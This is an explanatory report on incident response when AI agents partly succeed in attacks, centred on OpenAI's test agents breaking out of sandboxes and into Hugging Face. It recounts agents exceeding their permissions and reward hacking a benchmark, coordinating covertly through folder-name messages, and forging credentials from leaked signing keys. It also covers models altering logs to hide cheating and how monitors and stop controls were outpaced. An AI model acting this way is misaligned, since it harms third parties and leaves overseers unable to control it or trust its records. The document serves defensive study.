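# Incident response when a caught AI attack may have partly succeeded

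## What does it mean that an AI attack may have partly succeeded?

Incident response is what an organisation does after it finds that someone has attacked its computer systems. Staff work out what the attacker did, stop the attack, remove anything the attacker left behind and restore the systems. Security teams developed the practice for human intruders, and AI developers now also need it for attacks by their own models.

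A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights from one point in training, and a developer may keep many of them. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands and act over many steps. Developers test risky agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

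Suppose an alert shows that an agent has escaped its sandbox. Engineers end the run. In the logs they find an administrator account that the agent created and a few hundred of its commands. The attack has partly succeeded, but they do not yet know whether the agent also opened other accounts, read passwords that still work, or sent files out in the hours before the alert.

OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion describes how an agent replaced a trusted software image in an internal store with one of its own. The company confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any other job had then run the false image. Unlike the confirmed swap, that second finding could change if the records were incomplete or the search missed something.

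Searches are also limited in scope. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, six days after that period ended. The public account also grew as the work went on. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and added updates to the same page on 29 July and 26 August.

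Writers on AI risk use a broader term, loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a hypothetical state in which a system strays so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. A United Nations scientific panel sets a plainer threshold, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which is that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. After a partial success, the most important part of the first definition is the return to an earlier safe state, because a company can kill every process it knows of within an hour and still not know which earlier state was safe.

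### Four things that can remain

The hardest effect of an attack to undo is a copy of the model's weights outside the company. Once the weights have been exfiltrated, meaning moved out of their owner's control without permission, the developer can't delete them from someone else's server by doing anything on its own machines. A copy that then runs with no person directing it is an autonomous copy. Much of the evidence of exfiltration is in records of egress, the network traffic leaving a protected environment.

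A model may also still be running on the developer's own machines without the developer's permission or usual monitoring, which is called a rogue internal deployment. The weights never leave, so a search of outgoing traffic may miss it, and the job may look like any other among thousands. Even authorised jobs can be overlooked. OpenAI had reports by 23 July that all workloads of the model family behind the intrusion were down, but then found one more low-traffic checkpoint, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI does not describe that checkpoint as rogue.

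An attacker may also leave a foothold, which is anything that allows a return, such as an account, a key or a running program. A backdoor is a hidden change to software, access rights or a model that gives later access or sets off later behaviour. A credential is a password, token or key that proves identity to a system. Responders deal with a stolen credential by rotating it, which means issuing a replacement and cancelling the original. Losing a signing key is worse, because signing keys are used to issue credentials or certify software, and whoever holds one can forge either.

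Reversing an attack's visible change may leave the access it gained in place. In one of several June incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a model changed a service's settings to obtain a token for an internal data store. It later restored the settings but kept using the token, according to Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení* (2026). A reviewer who compared the settings before and after would have found no difference.

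The fourth possibility is that the attack damaged or falsified records, including research data, test results, and the logs investigators use to reconstruct events. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. A successful attempt would have made every other finding less reliable, because a company learns about stolen weights, hidden jobs and planted accounts largely from its logs.

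A part of the attack that is still in place can make further steps possible. For example, an agent with a forged administrator token could start an unmonitored job, and from that job it might reach the place where the model weights are stored.

### The standard response cycle

The usual reference for incident response comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States standards agency. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An event becomes an incident when, without lawful authority, it endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or computer systems. An event that violates a security policy, or imminently threatens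 to, is also an incident. An escape attempt is therefore an incident even if it achieved nothing.

The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle that ran from preparation through detection and containment to a review, which informed the next round of preparation. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually resolved one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues replace the cycle with six functions that run across the whole organisation, and want staff to share lessons as soon as they learn them. The older stage names are still convenient for following the work.

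The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, has adapted the cycle to AI systems. The last column of the table draws on CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

| Stage | NIST function | Work in an ordinary intrusion | CoSAI's additions for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | Set policy; decide who may shut systems down; write playbooks | List models, datasets and prompts; decide who may put new weights into service; encrypt checkpoints |
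| Detect | Detect | Monitor networks, accounts and software; declare an incident when events meet set criteria | Log prompts, outputs and tool calls; watch for unauthorised model versions |
| Contain | Respond | Keep the incident from spreading | Copy the weights as evidence; switch to a safe snapshot; disable an agent's tools |
| Eradicate | Respond | Delete malware, disable breached accounts, fix exploited weaknesses | Remove poisoned data; roll back to a secure model version |
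| Recover | Recover | Restore from clean backups or rebuild; check systems before use | Recreate or retrain the model from a trusted baseline; test it before release |
| Learn | Identify (Improvement) | Correct policy and practice throughout | Use incident material in later training; share attack methods |

Containment stops an attack from spreading while the attacker's traces are still in place, for example by cutting a network link or halting a process. Eradication means removing every foothold, but a team can remove only the footholds it has found. Recovery depends on both. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. They add that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system when a highly sophisticated intruder's methods are not fully known.

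The guidance on measuring an incident applies most directly to a partial success. It advises responders to look for indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an account name or an address, by which others can recognise the same attacker. Responders should search the machines they know the attacker targeted and other likely targets. The guidance warns that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely somewhere the organisation is not watching.

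CoSAI points out that a model will not generally give the same output twice, even from the same input, so an investigator cannot simply rerun an agent to see what it did. If nobody saved the raw outputs, part of the evidence is lost. This problem has no close parallel in ordinary computing. CoSAI also cautions that attackers may target AI tools used for forensic analysis, and recommends running those tools in isolation.

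But CoSAI mostly treats the AI system as the victim. Its categories cover stolen models, poisoned data and manipulated prompts. It does have an entry for "Rogue Agentic AI", but the example given is a system that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". An earlier plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described in Tech Policy Press (2024), had the same bias. Its tools include limiting how often users can query a model, switching off features and, as a last resort, full shutdown. They also include blocking users, which achieves nothing when no user directed the attack.

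### When the attacker is the developer's own model

A developer may run thousands of instances of the same model at once. Shutting down the instance that set off the alarm leaves the others running, with the same abilities and much the same tendencies. In July, agents in separate test runs passed credentials and working methods to one another through a shared internal software store.

At this scale, rare behaviour also becomes a practical problem. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere saw an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, try to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no route out. Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). At a rate just below that, ten million calls would produce nearly a hundred attempts,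 and a spot check of a few thousand logs would probably find none.

Responders also can't count on an instance stopping when told to, so containment has to restrict its access and computing power. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malware. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

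Unlike an outside intruder, who must first get in, a developer's agent starts inside with permissions that someone gave it on purpose. OpenAI had issued its agents shared credentials for the software store, and they built their first message board there without exploiting any vulnerability. In the access logs, such activity can look like an approved account using an approved service. Shared credentials also make it harder to tell which agent did what. The closest human comparison is an employee who abuses a position of trust. Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying human resources when an insider is malicious.

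Eradication may also have to cover other checkpoints and models trained from them, which would not be necessary after an intrusion by an outside attacker. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and OpenAI's later review found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased over one of the training runs behind the main model in the July intrusion. The agents that found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July, after engineers had rebuilt the store, had trained while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI eventually stopped training and inference for derivative models as well. CoSAI's suggestion of using incident material in later training needs more care when the attacker is a model, because that material records how the model got out and how engineers caught it.

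The investigation also has a conflict of interest. AI companies increasingly use models for security work, and after the intrusion OpenAI used its own models to search critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. If the reviewing model shares weights or training with the model under investigation, it may share its blind spots and, at worst, its aims. The July evidence gives limited support to the concern about shared aims, because OpenAI found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. But shared blind spots could weaken the review even if the reviewing model had no bad intent.

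### Motive and effect

OpenAI says that in the July incident its agents were cheating on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, by looking for the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score without doing the task. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

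The cheating still produced forged credentials, administrator accounts and control of a research cluster. Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI has confirmed only that the cluster was taken over, not how much of its computing the cluster represents. Either way, the access would have been just as useful to an agent trying to escape.

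Anyone who holds a stolen key can use it. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache, and used it to create a new administrator token. They didn't need a program left running on the machine, so a search for malware alone would not have removed the danger. Agents that day also created public network entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic, and a human criminal might have used them.

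Sometimes investigators cannot establish the motive. Cohere offered two explanations for the attempted upload to Beijing, a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and said that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which was right. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but was not certain.

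Motive still helps responders decide where to look first. An agent seeking test answers has an obvious use for credentials and private datasets, but much less for a copy of its own weights on an outside server. However, responders infer the motive from the agent's records, which may be incomplete or false, and motive can't rule out an effect that nobody has checked for.

Cheating may be too common for every case to start a full investigation. OpenAI says the vast majority of it consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Whether to investigate fully should depend on what the agent gained. Looking up an answer on a public web page usually leaves nothing to remove, but if an agent has held a signing key, the company has to replace keys and reconstruct a period of activity, regardless of why the agent obtained it.

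## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The intrusion began with a routine test. On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, just after rebuilding the internal software store that earlier agents had taken over. It then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known vulnerability and had to exploit it to reach a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions allowed agents to use only that vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

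Many agents had a task that nobody could complete as instructed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that ExploitGym's developers estimated that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. The three did the outside review for METR and Redwood Research, spending six days at OpenAI and working from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

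### Getting out, 7 to 10 July

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could request packages from the software store, which could fetch files from outside. The earliest runs in the reviewers' transcripts began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI says agents had loaded a page from a public bug tracker by 00:06 the next day.

On 8 July, agents also began leaving messages for one another as folder names in the store, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. An agent with an impossible task started the main message board by asking for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of those OpenAI launched, had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

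Agents used the board to divide up the work. Some assigned tasks, and an agent near the end of its budget could pass its notes to one with more time left. Agents also marked shared resources as taken and asked others to hold off, though this didn't always work. An investigator therefore can't reconstruct the attack from any one transcript.

On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that housed their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, so it went through the software store. The same day, agents broke into a test environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, was running on rented machines. The customer's application required no login. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform. The test environment was a more convenient base for the agents than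 the software store, particularly once Hugging Face had rejected some requests from OpenAI's servers as coming from bots.

The agents also found a leaked login for an account at an online storage service, which OpenAI doesn't name. From 9 to 13 July, they used the account to store stolen credentials and attack files. The account later helped link the two companies' investigations.

On 10 July an agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It checked that the tokens worked and posted them to the board.

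### The break-in, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face's servers automatically open the datasets users upload to show previews. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make the server return its own private files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Within half an hour, those credentials were on the message board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in.

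At about 16:00 UTC that day, an agent got a Hugging Face server to run its commands for the first time. Other agents repeated the method on more servers. To control the hijacked servers, the agents posted commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, which the servers checked every few seconds. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production servers.

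At about 01:30 on 12 July, as the attack was spreading, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that day all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents did some of the most serious damage. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. Late on 12 July they connected their base at Modal to the private network, and within two hours they had downloaded source code through it. In all, they took four private code repositories.

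The agents also copied private data. One agent used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge an access credential, then downloaded a 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. In another case, agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Searching only outgoing traffic could miss data that an attacker has stored on the victim's public site.

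On 13 July an agent altered a private source code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. Opening the proposal set off an automated job, but the change never reached Hugging Face's released software. The same day, Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems and contacted Modal to close their base there. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One took the error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

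The attack on Hugging Face therefore ended because Hugging Face ended it. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

### Which models took part, and what they were after

About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 95% of the agents to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. They can't rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size does not explain its larger role.

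OpenAI first described this model as "an even more capable pre-release model", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in its August technical report, it called the model a research prototype that it never intended to release. The outside reviewers did not examine whether the prototype might have contributed to public products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

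The research model carried out the main chain of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. One of its agents reproduced the main attack method on a different Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's access rules stopped it from reading the cluster's secrets. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

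OpenAI's explanation is that the agents were cheating by looking for the answers. The outside review puts more emphasis on their interest in how the scorer worked. Within an hour of the main board's first message, an agent had suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags. Another later confirmed the method, which let agents calculate the flag for any task. They held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the intended vulnerability. Hugging Face was attractive because it might hold records of other test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. The first search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent came across a restricted dataset of another model's runs on CyberGym.

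OpenAI had not switched on any such check, according to Wijk and colleagues, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed. The agents attacked Hugging Face, at least in large part, to get around a check that was not on.

The two accounts are compatible, since both describe cheating and different agents could want different things. The reviewers' account is better supported on the immediate purpose, because the reviewers could compare the agents' private reasoning with the messages the agents sent. Their account also explains why agents that already had the answers kept breaking into servers. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's machines were serving the ExploitGym target programs, so that agents could swap in easier ones, but the agents assigned to look found no connection.

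The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group's research. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

### What Hugging Face found on its own systems

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a combination of security alerts, which it uses a language model to sort. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Neither suggestion covered the actual case, in which OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its own models for a test.

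By then Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses that let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had rotated the credentials it knew the agents had touched and started rotating others as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend, so this change suggests that the earlier warnings did not reach anyone quickly enough.

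To work out what had happened, Hugging Face gave AI models a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

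A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's description of its method. Investigators recovered logs from a code sandbox that the agents had used, matched the commands in them against Hugging Face's own records, and decoded most of the material that the agents had encrypted. This produced a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily figures, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July. The total overstates what happened on Hugging Face's own servers, because the 3,779 actions on 9 July largely concern the agents' escape and their preparations elsewhere. It also leaves out any actions that investigators could not recover.

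Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked its published software and found it clean. OpenAI's August account is consistent with the software finding, since the one altered repository it describes never led to a release. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' private data, and OpenAI confirmed in August that its agents had downloaded files and dataset rows belonging to users.

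### How two investigations became one

The day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's public post contained no indicators of compromise that OpenAI's staff could have looked for in their own logs. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the breach as an attack by an unidentified AI agent system.

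OpenAI found the connection while investigating an attack by agents on its own research machines. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual requests involving accounts for the software store. Less than three hours later, the agents had read 956 secrets from the company's credential storage, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37.

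Responders found the account at the outside storage service while tracing how agents had gained control of the software store. They preserved its files and, on 20 July, discovered Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

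The matching credentials showed only that the two incidents might be connected, since two unrelated attackers could have obtained the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's software store. The network name is especially strong evidence because it pointed to a service inside OpenAI's research environment. Together, the three matches make coincidence unlikely, and the agents' transcripts later confirmed the link in detail.

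Neither company could easily have established this alone. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder but could not see the tests that produced it. OpenAI had the tests and the stolen credentials, but needed Hugging Face to recognise the credentials. By then, a week had passed since Hugging Face locked the agents out, and twelve days since agents first reached the internet.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, one day after making the connection. Axios quoted the company as calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

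### What the reports left out

Hugging Face could describe only what reached its own systems or left traces in the logs it recovered. It could not check what the agents did inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's technical report covers both sides but concentrates on the technical failures. OpenAI is separately reviewing how it handles signs of misbehaviour during training and testing, and it concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signs. So the report does not fully explain why staff who had seen agents misuse the software store in June and early July let the tests resume. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. OpenAI describes it as one of the experts hired to assist its outside lawyers.

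The METR and Redwood review had the narrowest scope. OpenAI set its dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The reviewers did not assess how far the agents had penetrated any system, whether they had used the board to attack other targets, or whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate. They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, but the reviewers say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

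Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. OpenAI based its report partly on their work, and both accounts relied on OpenAI's records. Any agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

The largest gap is the period from 13 to 19 July. The reviewers' copy of the message board has entries up to 19 July. They noticed that a later group of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages to prove who sent them. Because this happened after 13 July, the reviewers did not investigate what those agents were doing.

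## What should be stopped first, and who decides?

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026 a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a probe to see which network services respond, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the software store to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

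The evening before, agents had gained administrator access to the store and used it to create two accounts. OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the store offline. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance. Others at the company had known of the board for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that an internal team had seen an agent using it in May.

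### How much to stop

The least disruptive choice is to end only the run that set off the alarm. This is usually enough when a single agent has looked up an answer. It fails when agents work together, because the others can carry on from the stopped agent's notes.

Stopping every run of the same task makes sense if the task provokes the behaviour, as ExploitGym's impossible tasks did. But switching off ExploitGym would not have stopped all of the behaviour, because ordinary training tasks had provoked it too. On 8 May, an agent tried to get online through the software store because it couldn't open the Google Drive links its spreadsheet task depended on. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note in the store asking others to upload it.

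A developer can instead stop every instance of the model, in case the model has a tendency that appears across tasks. In July, stopping one model would not have been enough, because agents running on three different models attacked Hugging Face or OpenAI's own machines.

The widest option is to stop the whole model family, including models trained from the suspect one. This is right if the behaviour came from training, but it halts more useful work than any narrower option. If the company sells a related model, customers may lose service. OpenAI's products stayed available throughout July. One argument for treating products differently is that, in a test OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

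OpenAI started with the task and widened the shutdown over six days:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began ending active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Ended six workloads that models had created; disabled 311 store repositories used for messages; removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created; blocked ExploitGym from running; cut outbound network access for research sandboxes |
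| 23 July | Had reports that all workloads of the research model's family were down; locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running the model to produce output) for the research model, and for models derived from it |

OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on 25 July if every workload in the family was already down. The 25 July step may have been a formal ban. The checkpoint found afterwards shows why a report that everything has stopped needs checking.

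Stopping more at first and then narrowing the halt would have been safer. A paused training run can usually resume from its last checkpoint, so a false alarm wastes time and computing power, but a developer cannot recall weights that have left its systems. The loss from a pause can still be large. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

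The security company Check Point argues for stopping agents less often, according to the Finnish outlet ETN's article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. Check Point wants an immediate, automatic stop when an outsider has hijacked an agent. But it says a far more common problem is an agent that pursues its own task too hard, and it would rather steer that agent towards a safe alternative. It warns that staff may start to bypass controls that interrupt their work too readily. In Check Point's own experiments, offering alternatives prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did without controls.

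Those were laboratory results from a company that sells security products. Steering also works best before an agent does something harmful. Once an agent has administrator access, guiding its next action does not remove the accounts it has already created.

### Act at once or keep watching?

Teams facing human intruders sometimes deliberately wait before cutting off access. If they close one account, the intruder may notice and switch to a foothold the team hasn't found, or destroy the logs. If the team watches quietly first, it may find all the footholds and close them together.

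This argument is weaker when the attacker is the developer's own model. The developer controls the computers the model runs on, so it can stop every known instance at nearly the same time, leaving none to react. It also normally has transcripts of what each agent did, so it can learn afterwards much of what it would have learned by watching. Stopping the known instances could still alert a copy that the developer hasn't found or can't reach, but leaving them running is also dangerous because they might help that copy.

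Agents may also act too fast for responders to watch them safely. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may outpace human responders, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The July record supports their warning, since Hugging Face's server exposed its secrets within three minutes of an agent uploading the malicious dataset on 11 July.

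Eight days later, OpenAI took five and a half hours to go from an alert to stopping the runs. After reading the company's stored secrets, agents had full control of a host machine by 15:59 UTC, and at 16:48 one created a new administrator account. At 17:11 either an agent or an employee (OpenAI doesn't say which) deleted workloads and storage volumes the agents had made. If it was an agent, evidence may have disappeared 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI also doesn't say whether staff spent the time since the alert deliberately watching or working out what the alert meant.

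Partial action has also failed. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the vulnerable paths and took the shared credential away from new workloads. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Then the tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They had looked for another way through, but there is no sign that the repair alerted them to an investigation.

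### The network or the credentials first?

Cutting the network limits what can leave, and responders can do it without knowing which accounts an agent has stolen. But they also have to cut indirect routes, such as the software store that the July agents used. Even after the cut, an agent can still do damage inside.

Revoking a credential stops the attacker from using it anywhere, including on rented machines. However, responders can revoke only the credentials they know about. If they delete a false administrator account before replacing a stolen signing key, the attacker can use the key to create another account. If a credential belongs to another company, the developer has to ask that company to revoke it.

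The July evidence therefore favours stopping the model's output first, then closing outbound routes, including shared services. Signing keys come next, then individual accounts. OpenAI began ending runs on 19 July but did not delete the administrator account created that afternoon until 00:55 the next day. As the runs ended, fewer agents could use the account, but anyone else with the login still could.

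OpenAI has since built a faster way to take the first step. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that gives every research job an identification number. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks that number with Control Room. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses that job's requests, and the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. OpenAI put the check where the models run because research code is scattered and changes often.

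The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job, and on 19 July most of the delay came before that decision. Control Room also can't stop ordinary programs that agents have already started, such as the script that kept checking for commands on Hugging Face's hijacked servers.

### What to save before wiping machines

Wiping a machine destroys evidence along with the attacker's foothold. Responders can usually stop the model and isolate the machine without losing what is on its disks, so they needn't copy anything before taking those steps. But running programs, open connections and keys held in memory disappear when a machine loses power, so responders should copy memory before shutting the machine down, and copy the disks before rebuilding it.

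Copies also have to include the places where agents hid things. A backup of file contents alone would have missed the messages that agents began putting in folder names on 8 July. OpenAI preserved the storage when it took the store offline on 5 July. On 20 July it disabled the message repositories. Disabling a repository, unlike deleting it, can leave its contents available to investigators.

The model is also evidence. American agencies advise developers to preserve its weights and its training, evaluation and deployment environments to the extent an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Investigators need the exact checkpoint, with the instructions and tools it had, because a later version may behave differently. They also need the original transcripts.

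Keeping the weights of a model that has attacked its developer is risky. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

Some of the evidence will be on other companies' machines. Responders may want to delete stolen files from a public site at once to protect the victims. If OpenAI had done that at the outside storage service without first saving the agents' files, it might have missed its link to the Hugging Face break-in.

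Companies have to keep routine logs long enough for someone to discover that an incident happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police and that nobody detected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after a month would already have deleted the ones from the incident by then.

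### Who can order a stop

On-call staff had to make the decision on Saturday 27 June, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays. If only senior managers may stop a run, they have to be reachable at any hour, so giving on-call staff that authority is safer.

OpenAI is writing severity triggers for a new protocol it announced in August. The triggers will set the response to behaviour such as trying to get round a security boundary, coordinating across separate runs without permission, or defeating another company's security controls. OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The August report does not identify who will make these decisions.

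Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

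Under this rule, staff need proof to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. That would probably have changed the June decision. Responders had traced the port sweep to real agents using an improvised message board, so they could not have called the alert false. The board was also clearly the kind of coordination the new triggers cover. But the rule could still fail if staff dismiss an alert as false because they can explain it. It is also written for alerts from the new monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI does not say whether a port sweep would be severe enough to page anyone.

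A pause on 27 June would have come before 29 June, when agents are first known to have run their own code through the store. It would also have given responders a reason to search the store eight days earlier. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the July agents got out through a different vulnerability.

Security practitioners would have set a lower threshold for intervening. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which kinds of agent behaviour count as an incident, and lists scanning as one of them. It also recommends isolating the agent and investigating before restoring its access. Jake Williams, an IANS adviser, called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring around the store "nothing short of negligence".

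Allowing 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision would still have paused the runs on 19 July well before agents read the stored secrets. On 11 July, an hour would have been too long to keep Hugging Face's credentials off the message board. Some stops therefore have to be automatic. OpenAI now halts work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitor, itself a model, can also stop a job through Control Room, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports.

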